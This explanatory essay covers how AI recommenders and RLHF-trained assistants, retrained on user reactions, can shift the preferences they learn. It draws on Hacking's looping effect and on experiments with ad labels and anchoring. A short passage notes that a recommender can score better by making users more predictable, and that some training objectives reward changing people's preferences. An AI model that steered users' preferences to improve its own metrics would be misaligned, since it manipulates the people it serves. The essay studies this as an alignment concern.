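# When AI classification of people changes the preferences the AI is trained to serve

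## How can an AI system change the preferences it is trained to serve?

Many AI systems learn what to do from the reactions of the people who use them. Music and video services rank their catalogues by predicting what each customer will play, and companies train chat assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. But people respond to how they are classified and treated, whether by other people or by software. If a system's guess about a person changes that person, and engineers then train the system on the person's changed behaviour, the system is learning preferences it helped to change. Engineers usually treat preferences as something that existed before the system and that more data will measure more accurately. Philosophers, machine-learning theorists and AI safety researchers have each studied part of this feedback process, mostly under different names.

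### A jazz listener and four links

Suppose a woman joins a music service and in her first week plays a little of everything, with slightly more jazz than anything else. The service's software labels her a jazz fan and fills her home page with jazz. She now hears mostly jazz, and over some months she comes to like it more and clicks on it more often. The company retrains its software on the new clicks, and the label, which began as a weak guess, now fits her very well. An engineer who checked the predictions against the click log would conclude that they had improved.

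The loop has four links:

1. The system classifies the person, and the service acts on the result.
2. The person changes.
3. The person's feedback changes.
4. The company retrains the system on that feedback.

Classifying people could change them even before AI existed. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI-mediated societies, traces this to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people changed by a classification go on to change the classification itself.

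The loop stops if any link breaks. If the service had classified her as a jazz listener but kept showing her the same page as everyone else, the label could not have influenced her taste. If her taste had not changed, the preferences the system was trained to serve would have stayed the same. If she had come to love jazz but played it only on vinyl, the company would never have known. And if the company had frozen its model on the day she joined, her new clicks would not have changed it. The evidence is stronger for some of the four links than for others, and later sections examine them one by one.

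Companies document retraining fairly openly. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that ranks items on the YouTube Music home page. The model predicts clicks, watch time and several other kinds of engagement. Google trains it continuously on the past four weeks of logged impressions and engagement, and releases a new version at regular intervals. Users see the items that rank high and play some of them, and the next round of training uses those plays. The team also tried boosting the scores of new releases without changing the model, which was the lightest remedy it could think of, but continued training cancelled out the boost.

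That account doesn't require anyone's taste to change, though. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes changes in preferences from bias in the data, which a recommender's past choices can cause even when every user's preferences stay the same. So a home page that shows a smaller range of items over time is weak evidence that its users' tastes have narrowed.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which recommendations change users' tastes. Each of 1,000 simulated users had an interest in one item, measured from 0 to 1. The recommender estimated that interest from past clicks, promoted the item if the estimate was above 0.5, and was retrained after every round. Each recommendation moved the user's interest part of the way toward the content offered. If one jazz listener starts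 at 0.55 and is recommended jazz, while another starts at 0.45 and is not, and each round moves them a tenth of the remaining distance toward 1 and 0 respectively, then after ten rounds they are at about 0.84 and 0.16. The recommender's original classifications of both listeners now look very accurate. The simulated population polarised in the same way. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so the results show what happens if people drift toward what they see, but not whether they do.

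Serving a preference may not always strengthen it, since people can tire of music they hear too often. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, draw on their earlier work at the streaming service Deezer to report that interest in a newly released song tends to start low, rise as listeners get to know it, and then fall as they tire of it. That finding concerns single songs, and listeners may take longer to tire of a whole genre, but someone who is recommended only jazz could still end up wanting other music. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a loop self-negating when people's responses prevent the predicted outcome, and self-fulfilling when the prediction causes the outcome.

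### Classifiers, reward models and human feedback

A classifier is a program that takes measurements of something and returns a category. Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers usually collect examples with known answers and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The output is often a probability, which a cut-off, such as the 0.5 in the simulation, turns into a label. Commercial recommenders often skip the label and rank items by the predicted chance of a click. The word "classification" covers both methods, since it makes little difference to a listener whether the database holds the words "jazz fan" or a figure of 0.83 beside every saxophone record.

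Chat assistants get to a similar place by a longer road. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the stages that follow, which together go by the abbreviation RLHF. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, since comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The standard formula connecting the numbers to the choices is

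P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point gives answer A a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Only differences count: add ten to every score and the predictions stay the same.

The next step is policy training, where "policy" means a model's way of choosing its outputs. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that score well. Engineers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy that changes too much can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

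A reward model usually predicts what a pool of annotators likes, rather than what one person likes. Whether changes in users' preferences affect training depends on whose feedback the company collects and when. If it collects comparisons only once, from paid annotators, the reward model won't reflect later changes in its users' preferences. But engineers can also refine the reward model repeatedly, using the updated language model and new human feedback, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

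Some companies also train on their customers' reactions directly. OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. A programmer could in principle use a model in the afternoon that had learned from their own complaints that morning. These products show that AI systems are being retrained on users' reactions, but not that anyone's preferences have shifted as a result.

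### Four changes that look alike in the data

Suppose jazz made up 40 per cent of the listener's plays in January and 70 per cent in June. At least four things could explain the increase.

The listener's taste may not have changed. In January the service had perhaps fifty plays to learn from, and a dozen of them were lullabies for a visiting nephew. By June the log reflects the taste she had all along, because the system has learned more about her. The method is designed for this case, and retraining on the June data makes the service better.

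A listener may be acting strategically to control her recommendations. If she has noticed that playing one pop song brings on a week of pop, she may play her pop elsewhere and give every jazz track a thumbs-up to keep the recommendations the way she likes them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour with 750 participants and a music player they had built. They used the same recommendation method throughout but randomly varied what they told people about it. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly paid attention to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly paid attention to listening time. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, differences in musical taste are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants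 described doing something similar on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

Her reported preference, meaning her clicks and ratings, may also have changed without any scheming and without any change in what she wants. Jazz is now at the top of the page, and she may tap whatever is nearest or leave it running while she cooks. Sguerra and colleagues point out that curiosity and sessions left running both produce data that resembles liking. Pagan and colleagues add that the time a user spends on an item depends on what the recommender offered earlier, whether or not the offer changed the user's interests.

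The listener may instead want something different from what she wanted in January. In a record shop with no recommendations in sight, she would now walk to the jazz shelves, which she would not have done then. Only this kind of change, in her preference state, is a preference shift. That state includes more than taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs and emotions. Her ear may have changed, or she may have come to believe that clever people listen to jazz. Even a real shift may have a cause other than the service, such as a new boyfriend who plays the trumpet.

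The log shows 70 per cent in each of these cases, and several of them could easily apply to the same listener at once. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that once a system trains repeatedly on its users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Researchers also blur these cases. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on feedback loops and complain that many of those on strategic behaviour assume a change in people's real qualities, when the researchers often mean only a change in what an observer can measure.

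Confusing these cases matters because retraining has a different effect in each. When people game one algorithm, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under another, so a model trained on it may fail when the company changes its methods. When people tap the nearest item, a model trained on those taps partly learns the layout of the page. After a preference shift, the retrained model may be right about what a listener wants in June, but its data no longer reflect what she wanted when she signed up in January.

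### Knowing the label and being treated by it

A classification can affect people because they learn of it or because others treat them according to it. In a lending example from Fybish and Susnjak, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments help cause the default. This can happen even if the borrower doesn't know that a score exists. The label in this example changes the borrower's finances, whereas the jazz label would have to change what a listener wants, but a page full of jazz also acts on a listener who doesn't know about the label.

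For a decade, Spotify's recommendation software drew conclusions about listeners that they couldn't see, according to The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026). In March 2026, Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced a page where listeners can see the service's description of their taste, for instance that they are starting to explore 1990s alternative rock. They can flag mistakes and ask for more or less of something. The test began with paying subscribers in New Zealand, and by September the feature was open to eligible Premium listeners, as Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) reported. A listener who reads that she is becoming a jazz fan can ignore the entry or correct it, but she can also believe it and start buying jazz records.

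The distinction matters for anyone who wants to test or interrupt the loop. An experimenter can tell people a made-up label without changing their recommendations, or change the recommendations without telling them, and the results may differ. A company that hides its labels removes the influence of being told the label, but not the influence of the recommendations. Showing the labels gives people a chance to object, but also gives them a label to live up to.

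In practice the two overlap, because people can guess the label from a home page full of saxophones. In a survey by Cen and colleagues, some people said they disguised their preferences so that the algorithm would not pigeonhole them. They were reacting to a classification they suspected, and people can react this way even when their suspicion is wrong.

### What the assumption of fixed preferences hides

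Carroll and colleagues observe that existing methods of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences, represent those preferences by a single reward function that doesn't change. The reward model described above, for example, bases its score only on the prompt and the answer, so it can't account for the date or the state of the person judging. A model of this kind fitted to the jazz listener's choices can only treat those from January and June as noisy measurements of one taste.

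Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, makes the related assumption that the distribution of the data is fixed, so the model's predictions cannot change it. Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they have to predict, drops this assumption.

If preferences are assumed to be fixed, the rise in jazz plays cannot count as a change in the listener's taste, only as better knowledge of her or as noise in her behaviour. The usual measures of success would not reveal a change either, because accuracy rises whether the software has learned what she likes or she has become easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, note that a recommender can do its job better by making its users more predictable. Some training objectives contain an influence incentive, meaning that every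 optimal policy under them changes how people's preferences evolve. To find out whether its software had changed the listener, the music service would need a record of what she wanted in January and an estimate of how her taste would have developed on its own, and her click history contains neither.

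## How do classifications change the people classified?

Doctors, courts and statisticians were classifying people long before music services did. In 1983, Ian Hacking, the philosopher who named the looping effect, began studying how classification affects people. Over the next two decades, his cases included multiple personality, autism, child abuse, suicide and obesity. His British Academy lecture *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) brings these studies together under two slogans. "Making up people" means that a new scientific classification can create a new kind of person, which people then experience as a way to be. "The looping effect" means that studying a kind of person changes the people studied, so they are not the fixed target researchers tend to assume.

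Hacking argues that a classification can create a kind of person. In 1955, he says, nobody could live as a multiple, meaning a person with multiple personality. People didn't understand themselves that way, or deal with their families and employers that way, and by 1985 some did. This is different from claiming that there were no multiples in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject that claim because they think the multiples of 1955 went undiagnosed, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no real multiples in 1985 either, but both can accept Hacking's claim. He makes the same claim about autism, although he has no doubt that there were autistic children before the psychiatrist Leo Kanner singled them out in 1943. So a condition can be real, and even have a biological cause, while its name changes what it is like to have it.

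### Multiple personality, step by step

Multiple personality disorder was a diagnosis for people who seemed to have several personalities, called alters, that took turns in control. Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks the loop in this case into five steps, and the details come from Hacking's history.

1. Experts introduce a concept and a label. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, similar to some that doctors had discussed a century earlier and largely forgotten, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality.
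2. Clinicians apply the label to particular people and treat them accordingly. Drawing out more alters became part of the therapy.
3. Some of those people come to identify with the label, knowingly or not. More and more unhappy people showed the symptoms that their doctors expected. When psychiatrists settled on early sexual abuse as the cause, with the memories repressed, patients obligingly retrieved the memories.
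4. The patients acquire new characteristics. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17.
5. Experts revise the concept. A large number of alters joined the standard set of symptoms, so the next patients met therapists who were looking for more of them.

People diagnosed with multiple personality disorder also began to socialize as a group. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split bars" for them in the way that there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to show several distinct personalities, and patients no longer came to them with such personalities.

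This evidence is historical, so we can't observe what would have happened in the 1970s without the diagnosis. Some of the rise from two alters to 17 may have occurred because therapists asked more questions and counted more generously. But the symptoms followed the experts' expectations as they rose and then fell, which is hard to explain if the psychiatrists were only recording what was already there.

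Hacking insists that a name alone does not change people. His framework has five interacting elements: the classification, the people classified, institutions, knowledge and experts. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, an annual conference, weekend training courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows on American television. "Knowledge" covers whatever the experts teach and the public picks up, true or not, such as the belief that 5 per cent of the population had the disorder. The experts also disagreed. When a new patient announced that she had multiple personality, one doctor in Ontario would ask for her health insurance card and say that the person named on it was the only one in treatment. Hacking thinks that a patient who accepted this would probably become a very different kind of person from one who went to a doctor who believed in the disorder. Comparing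 the two doctors' patients could have tested this, but he reports no such comparison.

### What Hacking added to labelling theory

Sociologists had already developed labelling theory from research on crime. It holds that calling someone a criminal can help make them commit more crimes. Laimann (2018), in *Capricious Kinds*, treats this as the first phase of Hacking's loop, in which people change in response to a classification. Labelling theorists didn't discuss what may happen next. The people can change so much that they no longer fit the original description, and whoever is in charge of the classification then revises it.

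In an account that Laimann takes from one of Hacking's books, the diagnosis of schizophrenia twice changed what patients reported, and their reports then changed the diagnosis. When psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis, they emphasised flat affect, a lack of visible emotion, and regarded hearing voices as a minor problem that many conditions shared. Patients therefore had little reason to hide their voices, and many told their doctors about them. About thirty years later, psychiatrists drawing up working criteria found that voices were universal among people with the diagnosis, and made them a major criterion. Then people began trying to avoid the diagnosis, so patients stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gradually gave voices less weight.

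In that story, the main change was in what patients told their doctors. Fewer of them may have heard voices, or just as many may have heard them but not said so. A classification can therefore change what people report, and be revised in response, without any change in what they experience, just as a listener's clicks can change while her taste stays the same. Evidence that a classification and people's behaviour have changed each other is not enough to show that anyone's inner life has changed.

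People may also move away from a label. Khalidi gives the example of parents who reject the description "child abuser" and change their behaviour so that it no longer applies. Feedback is congruent when people find that a label makes sense of their lives and grow to match it, as the multiples did. It is incongruent when they find the label false or unwelcome and act against it. Both occurred in the history of homosexuality. Doctors made homosexuality a medical category in the late nineteenth century, some people came to understand themselves through that category, and gay liberation later took control of it from the doctors.

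### Dogs, marijuana and bacteria

In the 1990s Hacking called categories like these interactive kinds, because their members can change in response to being classified. He contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) attributes two conclusions to him: that the human sciences cannot make lasting predictions about their subjects, since the subjects keep changing, and that looping separates the human sciences from the natural ones. Philosophers often ask whether interactive kinds can be natural kinds, meaning groupings like water or a biological species that scientists can rely on to explain and predict things. By 2006 Hacking had given up both terms and denied that either picked out a distinct class. His critics kept arguing about the conclusions, which don't depend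 on those terms.

Khalidi objects that dogs are an interactive kind, because classifying the animals changed them, which in turn changed how people classified them. About 15,000 years ago people began to pick out the tamer wolves and, perhaps without meaning to, to breed from them. The descendants grew tamer still, and eventually so unlike wolves that people needed new categories, first "dog" and later others such as "golden retriever". Another philosopher, Rachel Cooper, makes a similar case about marijuana, which Tsou takes further. After governments classed the plant as an illegal drug, growers raised it in secret and bred much stronger strains. Botanists have since had to revise their classification of cannabis to include the new varieties, and some now divide it into several species.

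Hacking answered that although doctors poison tuberculosis bacteria partly because they have classified them as harmful, "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words." Khalidi replies that words alone don't change people either. Somebody has to spread the label, apply it and treat people differently because of it, and Hacking makes much the same point in his own five-part framework. Hacking also pointed out that breeding takes many generations. But trainers change individual dogs within their lifetimes, and Khalidi sees no reason why a slow loop should count for less than a fast one. Cooper grants that only people respond to ideas, but adds, in a passage that Tsou quotes, that only bacteria respond to antibiotics. Anyone who treats people as a special case therefore has to explain why being affected by ideas matters more.

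Looping, then, is probably not unique to people. The dogs matter for AI because treatment alone changed the wolves, which never knew they had been classified as tame.

### Labels that change people and still hold

Tsou first argued in 2007 that Hacking conflates classificatory feedback with looping. Classificatory feedback is the effect a label has on the people who receive it, and nearly all labels have one. Looping occurs only if a significant number of those people change in roughly the same way, and by enough that experts have to revise the category. A diagnosis of HIV can leave someone frightened or stigmatised, but experts don't have to redefine HIV, and antiretroviral drugs still work. Tsou thinks that psychiatric diagnoses can be stable for the same reason if they track something biological. A large cross-cultural study found the same core symptoms everywhere in people with depression,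 including sadness, joylessness and lack of energy. Other symptoms vary, with patients in China complaining more of headaches and dizziness, and Western patients more of guilt. Tsou allows that looping may have produced these local differences, but he thinks the core symptoms do not change.

This works against the claim that every classification of people loops. Tsou's argument depends on reading Hacking as making that claim, though Tsou concedes in a footnote that Hacking could be read more modestly. The lecture supports the modest reading. Hacking says that if a rare genetic anomaly turns out to cause most autism, the anomaly is a fixed target, while the disability as people live it changes. On this reading, the two philosophers disagree only about how often loops occur, and neither offers a count. One case they disagree about is schizophrenia, which Tsou lists among the conditions that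 don't loop. Both could be right, since the underlying biology could have stayed the same for a century while patients' reports and the official criteria changed.

According to Tsou, categories are most likely to loop when people fill them by imitating a stereotype or adopting a role. He doesn't discuss musical taste, but "jazz fan" seems much closer to that kind of category than to a biological category like HIV.

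### The trouble with labels that come true

Laimann accepts most of these criticisms but thinks both sides have been worrying about the wrong thing. Human kinds cause trouble when their members change in ways that no theory predicted, and Laimann calls such kinds capricious. By contrast, biologists can cope with some bacteria changing their entire genome many times over in thirty hours, because they understand how bacteria evolve. Laimann traces the problem with capricious kinds to the combination of the properties that define the category and the social position people occupy once others recognise them as members. Unemployed people, for example, have no paid work and are available for it, but they also face a stigma. Researchers who wanted to know why unemployed people had worse health looked mostly at lack of money and loss of routine. Laimann cites evidence that the stigma itself does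 harm, which those studies were not designed to detect.

The effects of a social position are hard to predict because they can oppose each other. Someone with a criminal record may be shaken by the label and resolve to stop committing crimes, but the same label may rule out most of the jobs that would make this possible. The position itself also changes. The Stonewall riots of 1969 led to a gay liberation movement that transformed what it meant to be homosexual, but historians have little way of testing their explanations for why the riots had this effect.

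Hacking wrote mostly about people who change until their labels no longer fit. Laimann argues that labels can hinder knowledge more when people change to fit them, because experts can see a problem when a category stops fitting but see only success when it fits better. In an example that goes back to John Stuart Mill, a society believes that men and women naturally differ in character and ability, and it raises them and arranges its institutions accordingly. Men and women then turn out as expected, scientists measure the differences and report them as natural, and the belief grows stronger. The engineer who checks the jazz listener's label against her click log would likewise see only that the label fits.

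Laimann's argument has limits. The philosopher Ron Mallon, whose work Laimann discusses, expects feedback to stabilise human kinds more often than it changes them, which would give researchers time to catch up. Once researchers understand a feedback mechanism, they can also include it in their explanations like any other cause and use it to predict where a generalisation will stop holding. Research on gender has partly done this. Laimann agrees that it is possible and concludes only that it is difficult, so researchers who study human kinds should be cautious but don't need a new kind of science.

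### Does a person have to know about the label?

Companies never disclose many of their machine classifications, so it matters whether a loop can run without the classified person's knowledge. Hacking sometimes wrote as if it could not. The anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued that microbes also adapt to being classified, since they mutate when people try to wipe them out. Hacking replied that the microbes' adaptation isn't caused by any awareness of what people are doing to them.

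Hacking's own examples suggest that a classification can change people who are unaware of it. Young children and people with severe autism may not know how others classify them, but he allowed that the loop between classification and behavior could run through their families. He also wrote that women refugees who speak no English may acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because of how they are classified. Khalidi concludes that awareness isn't necessary for these loops, though it speeds them up. People who know what others are doing to them can respond at once, while most of the change from wolf to dog took generations.

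There is still a case for requiring awareness. In the lecture, Hacking says that looping occurs through people's experience of themselves as a certain kind of person, and it is hard to see how someone could experience herself as a multiple without some version of the idea. Distinguishing his two slogans reduces the disagreement. A person can change because of a classification she has never heard of, as long as others act on it, but to be made up as a new kind of person, she needs at least a hint of what the kind is. A listener may come to like jazz without any hint, but to think of herself as a jazz fan she would have to be told, guess, or arrive at the idea on her own.

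Even Khalidi assumes that somebody knows about the classification, if only the people who devised it and apply it. This assumption holds only loosely for a music recommender. Its engineers know that it scores listeners, but it can fill a listener's home page with jazz based on a score that perhaps no human has ever looked at.

### When the classifier is a machine

Psychiatrists gave multiple personality a name, a list of symptoms and a theory of its cause, but machine categories often have none of these. In *Artificial intelligence and identity*, Bjerring and Busch (2024) describe how a typical system represents a person as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each recorded attribute, and infers what the person will do from what similar people have done. They call the result the "statistical individual", made up of the attributes that place someone in a group and whatever else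 the system infers from membership of that group.

People would struggle to recognise themselves in many of the attributes used to classify them. A Danish system called ASTA, no longer in use, estimated how likely newly unemployed people were to stay out of work for a long time. Its roughly 50 inputs included the longitude of the person's home, the average time of day of their meetings at the job centre, and the number of social workers on the case. Bjerring and Busch call such properties "non-self-relatable" and offer a rough test, which is whether the person would mention the property in the relevant chapter of their life story. Few people would mention how long they charge their phones when telling the story of their finances, though research has linked charging time to conscientiousness, a trait that interests lenders.

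This suggests that machine categories affect people's self-understanding less than diagnoses do, because people cannot model themselves on a longitude. But Bjerring and Busch make a philosophical argument about how algorithms represent people, and they leave the effect on people's self-conception to later work. Their examples also show that a system with obscure inputs can produce a clear output, such as "likely to be unemployed for a long time," which a person could easily accept as a description of themselves. Classifications can still change people through how they are treated, whether or not anyone understands the category.

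Machines can also revise their categories much faster. Psychiatrists took about thirty years to make voices a main criterion for schizophrenia, while Cursor can retrain its coding model within hours. In the cases that Hacking studied, somebody had to notice that people no longer fitted the description and decide to change it. Automatic retraining makes the adjustment without anyone noticing a mismatch, so it may remove the one warning sign that Laimann thought experts could count on. (How closely this resembles a looping effect in mathematical terms is a separate question, which comes up later.)

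Old data can still shape a system's classifications even if the system is retrained often. In *Loops, ladders and links*, a paper on social media, Fourcade and Johns (2020) point out that the more data a system has already absorbed, the less difference any new item makes. Bjerring and Busch imagine a borrower who regards his old overdrafts as the hard lesson that made him careful with money. The bank's algorithm still counts them against him, so his classification doesn't reflect how he has changed. A model trained only on recent data, like YouTube Music's, would stop using such old records sooner. How quickly classifications reflect changes in people therefore depends partly on how much past data engineers decide to keep.

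Fourcade and Johns argue that people and machine-learning systems learn from each other, and that the effect depends on how a system sorts people. Some systems rank people along a scale. Social media users who want to stay visible learn to post often and respond to others, and some pay for extra exposure. Other systems group people by similarity, which is easier when a person behaves consistently, so users may "play to type". One heavy user told them that "you want to mimic the behavior" of the people whose approval you hope to win. This account of how a system could make people more predictable is plausible, but it rests on examples and other researchers' studies, and one user's remark can't show how common the habit is. It also doesn't show whether people who play to type come to like behaving that way, which experiments on labelled consumers address more directly.

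With enough variables, every user becomes a unique combination, which Fourcade and Johns call "a category of one". They retell a story from Christopher Wylie, who worked at Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in the 2016 American election. Wylie's team searched its data for people who both gave money to anti-gay churches and shopped at organic food stores. They found a handful, and Wylie went to meet one of them. Those people had presumably never thought of themselves as a group. People diagnosed with multiple personality could meet each other at a conference and at least one bar, but someone in a category of one has no fellow members to meet.

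Personal categories change the conditions for a loop. Tsou held that many people must change in a similar way before experts need to revise a category. A system that keeps a separate profile for each user can revise a profile when only that user changes, so a loop can involve just one person. But a personal profile gives the user no public stereotype to copy, and much of the first phase in Hacking's cases depended on stereotypes. Many services combine shared and personal categories by putting a familiar name like "jazz fan" on a profile that nobody else shares.

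A category without a name is also harder to dispute. Sceptical psychiatrists could challenge multiple personality in public, and gay people could organise against what doctors said about them. Hacking counts such resistance among the forces that shape kinds of people. A recommender's engineers are experts too, but they can tune it without a theory of what a jazz fan is, so critics may have no theory to challenge. Listeners in the same unnamed cluster also have no way of finding one another.

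People do resist the systems themselves. Fourcade and Johns mention welfare workers who intervene in automated decisions to help their clients, and legal professionals who drag their feet over predictive tools in criminal justice. They also cite the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who found that surveillance leads people in marginalised communities to avoid institutions that keep records on them, even when they risk losing valuable services. Avoidance may not achieve much on a social media platform, because an algorithm can also use a user's absence to make inferences.

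## Do people come to want what an algorithm says they want?

Researchers who study advertising and recommendation can run a kind of experiment that Hacking couldn't, since he couldn't give a diagnosis to one group of patients and withhold it from a similar group. They tell randomly chosen people that an algorithm has reached some conclusion about them, tell other people something different, and compare what the groups say, choose and buy. This can show that the algorithm's conclusion had an effect, but what changed is harder to tell, because people can answer a questionnaire differently or give a different star rating without their tastes having changed.

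### An advertisement as a label

Websites often choose advertisements based on what a visitor has searched for, browsed and bought. A woman who sees an advertisement for hiking boots, and knows that her browsing prompted it, can infer that a system has classed her as outdoorsy. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call such an advertisement an "implied social label". In four studies, they found that people adjusted their view of themselves to match the label, and that this new self-image affected what they intended to buy and other related behavior.

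Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments. In it, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites they chose, and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. They then showed everyone a discount coupon for the restaurant and asked how likely they were to buy it.

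Students who believed that their browsing had prompted the advertisement were more likely to say that it implied sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy the coupon. Students who believed it was based on their age and gender were no more interested in buying than those who had been told nothing. All the students saw the same advertisement, so its wording can't explain the difference. Feeling singled out can't explain it either, because the age and gender group also believed the advertisement was targeted at them. Unlike an inference from age, which applies to people of that age in general, an inference from browsing is about the individual.

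The effect depends on people believing that the advertiser has drawn a conclusion from their behaviour and finding that conclusion plausible. When the researchers used advertisements for outdoor products, people with no interest in the outdoors didn't change their self-image or their behaviour. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers give the example of someone who searches for fast food and ways to microwave dinner, and who would dismiss an advertisement for an upscale restaurant as irrelevant. Labels of this kind therefore seem to exaggerate leanings that people already have. The label "jazz fan" could have this effect on the jazz listener, who played slightly more jazz than anything else in her first week.

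Another experiment used an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product. People who thought it was targeted at them saw themselves as greener. The university reports that they were also more likely to donate to an environmental cause, though the researchers' own article says only that they were more interested in donating. Donating doesn't involve the advertised product, so this result suggests that the label changed more than people's opinion of one purchase.

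It is less clear that the students' tastes changed. Thinking of yourself as a sophisticated eater is different from enjoying sophisticated food, and the study couldn't test enjoyment because nobody could eat at Eatery 21. But a preference state includes beliefs as well as tastes. If a student wants the coupon because she now thinks she is the kind of person who eats at such places, what she wants has changed, at least for the next few minutes. The coupon measure also recorded only a stated intention, which didn't commit the students to anything.

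Direct replications are hard to find. In the nearest follow-up, a master's thesis titled *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested whether unflattering labels, such as those implied by advertisements for wrinkle cream, also change how people see themselves. Petro assigned 120 people to see flattering or unflattering advertisements, personalised or not, or no advertisements. The results gave "some support" to the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements temporarily shift self-image. Petro had expected the shift to come from a feeling of having an audience, but the data didn't support this. If the five groups were equal in size, each had only about 24 people, so the study is weak evidence for or against the effect.

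Petro also describes related work that makes the plausibility condition less reassuring. In interviews that Eslami and colleagues published in 2018, people looked at the interests that advertising systems had inferred about them. When an inference was wrong, many searched for something they had done that might justify it instead of concluding that the algorithm was wrong. A false label may therefore become plausible because the person finds evidence for it.

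*Algorithm-Generated Identity Labeling Promotes Identity-Consistent Product Preferences* (2025) reports three studies in which people received identity labels from either an algorithm or a human. Those labeled by an algorithm more strongly preferred products that fitted the label. They also expected the algorithm to be more accurate and identified more strongly with its label. This comparison measures how much more an algorithm's label affects preferences than a human's, but not the effect of having a label at all.

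### How a predicted rating pulls a rating

Many recommenders show a customer how much she will probably like something, such as "4.5 out of 5", and later ask her to rate it herself. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen, even when they can see that it came from spinning a wheel of fortune. This effect is called anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings also anchor people's tastes, which have no right answer. They presented three experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and published the journal version as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

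In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a predicted rating that was supposedly calculated for them, but the researchers had set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high prediction before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low prediction before watching rated it 2.78. People who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The high and low groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions.

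For the second experiment the team built a working recommender, which estimated each person's rating of an unseen show from ratings of similar shows. The 197 participants watched different programmes, so their raw ratings weren't comparable. The researchers instead used rating drift:

rating drift = submitted rating − the system's true prediction.

The true prediction is the one the recommender calculated, before the researchers altered the number on the screen. Suppose the system calculates 3.0 for a viewer, the screen displays 4.5, and after watching she gives the show 3.5. Her rating drift is 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5. This drift alone doesn't show that the display influenced her, since the original prediction may have been too low. But when the researchers choose at random who sees a raised number and who sees a lowered one, such errors average out, and the difference in average drift between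 the groups measures the display's influence.

Drift averaged +0.40 among viewers who saw a prediction raised by 1.5 stars and −0.12 among those who saw one lowered by 1.5 stars, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. It averaged +0.13 among viewers who saw the true prediction and +0.14 among those who saw none, so showing the true prediction made almost no difference on average.

The third experiment used jokes, which let the team test each of 61 people many times. The researchers raised or lowered the predicted ratings by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Participants' own ratings moved in proportion, by an average of 0.35 stars per star of shift. The team later cited 0.35 as the general figure, but the television experiments work out closer to 0.2. The correlation between the shift and the change in a person's ratings averaged 0.37, but it ranged from 0.87 for the most suggestible participant to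 −0.27 for someone whose ratings tended to move the other way.

Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a show 3.0 stars on her own, but a faulty system shows her a predicted rating of 4.5. At 0.35 stars for each star of error in the displayed prediction, her rating rises to about 3.5. The prediction was off by 1.5 stars, but the recorded error is only about 1.

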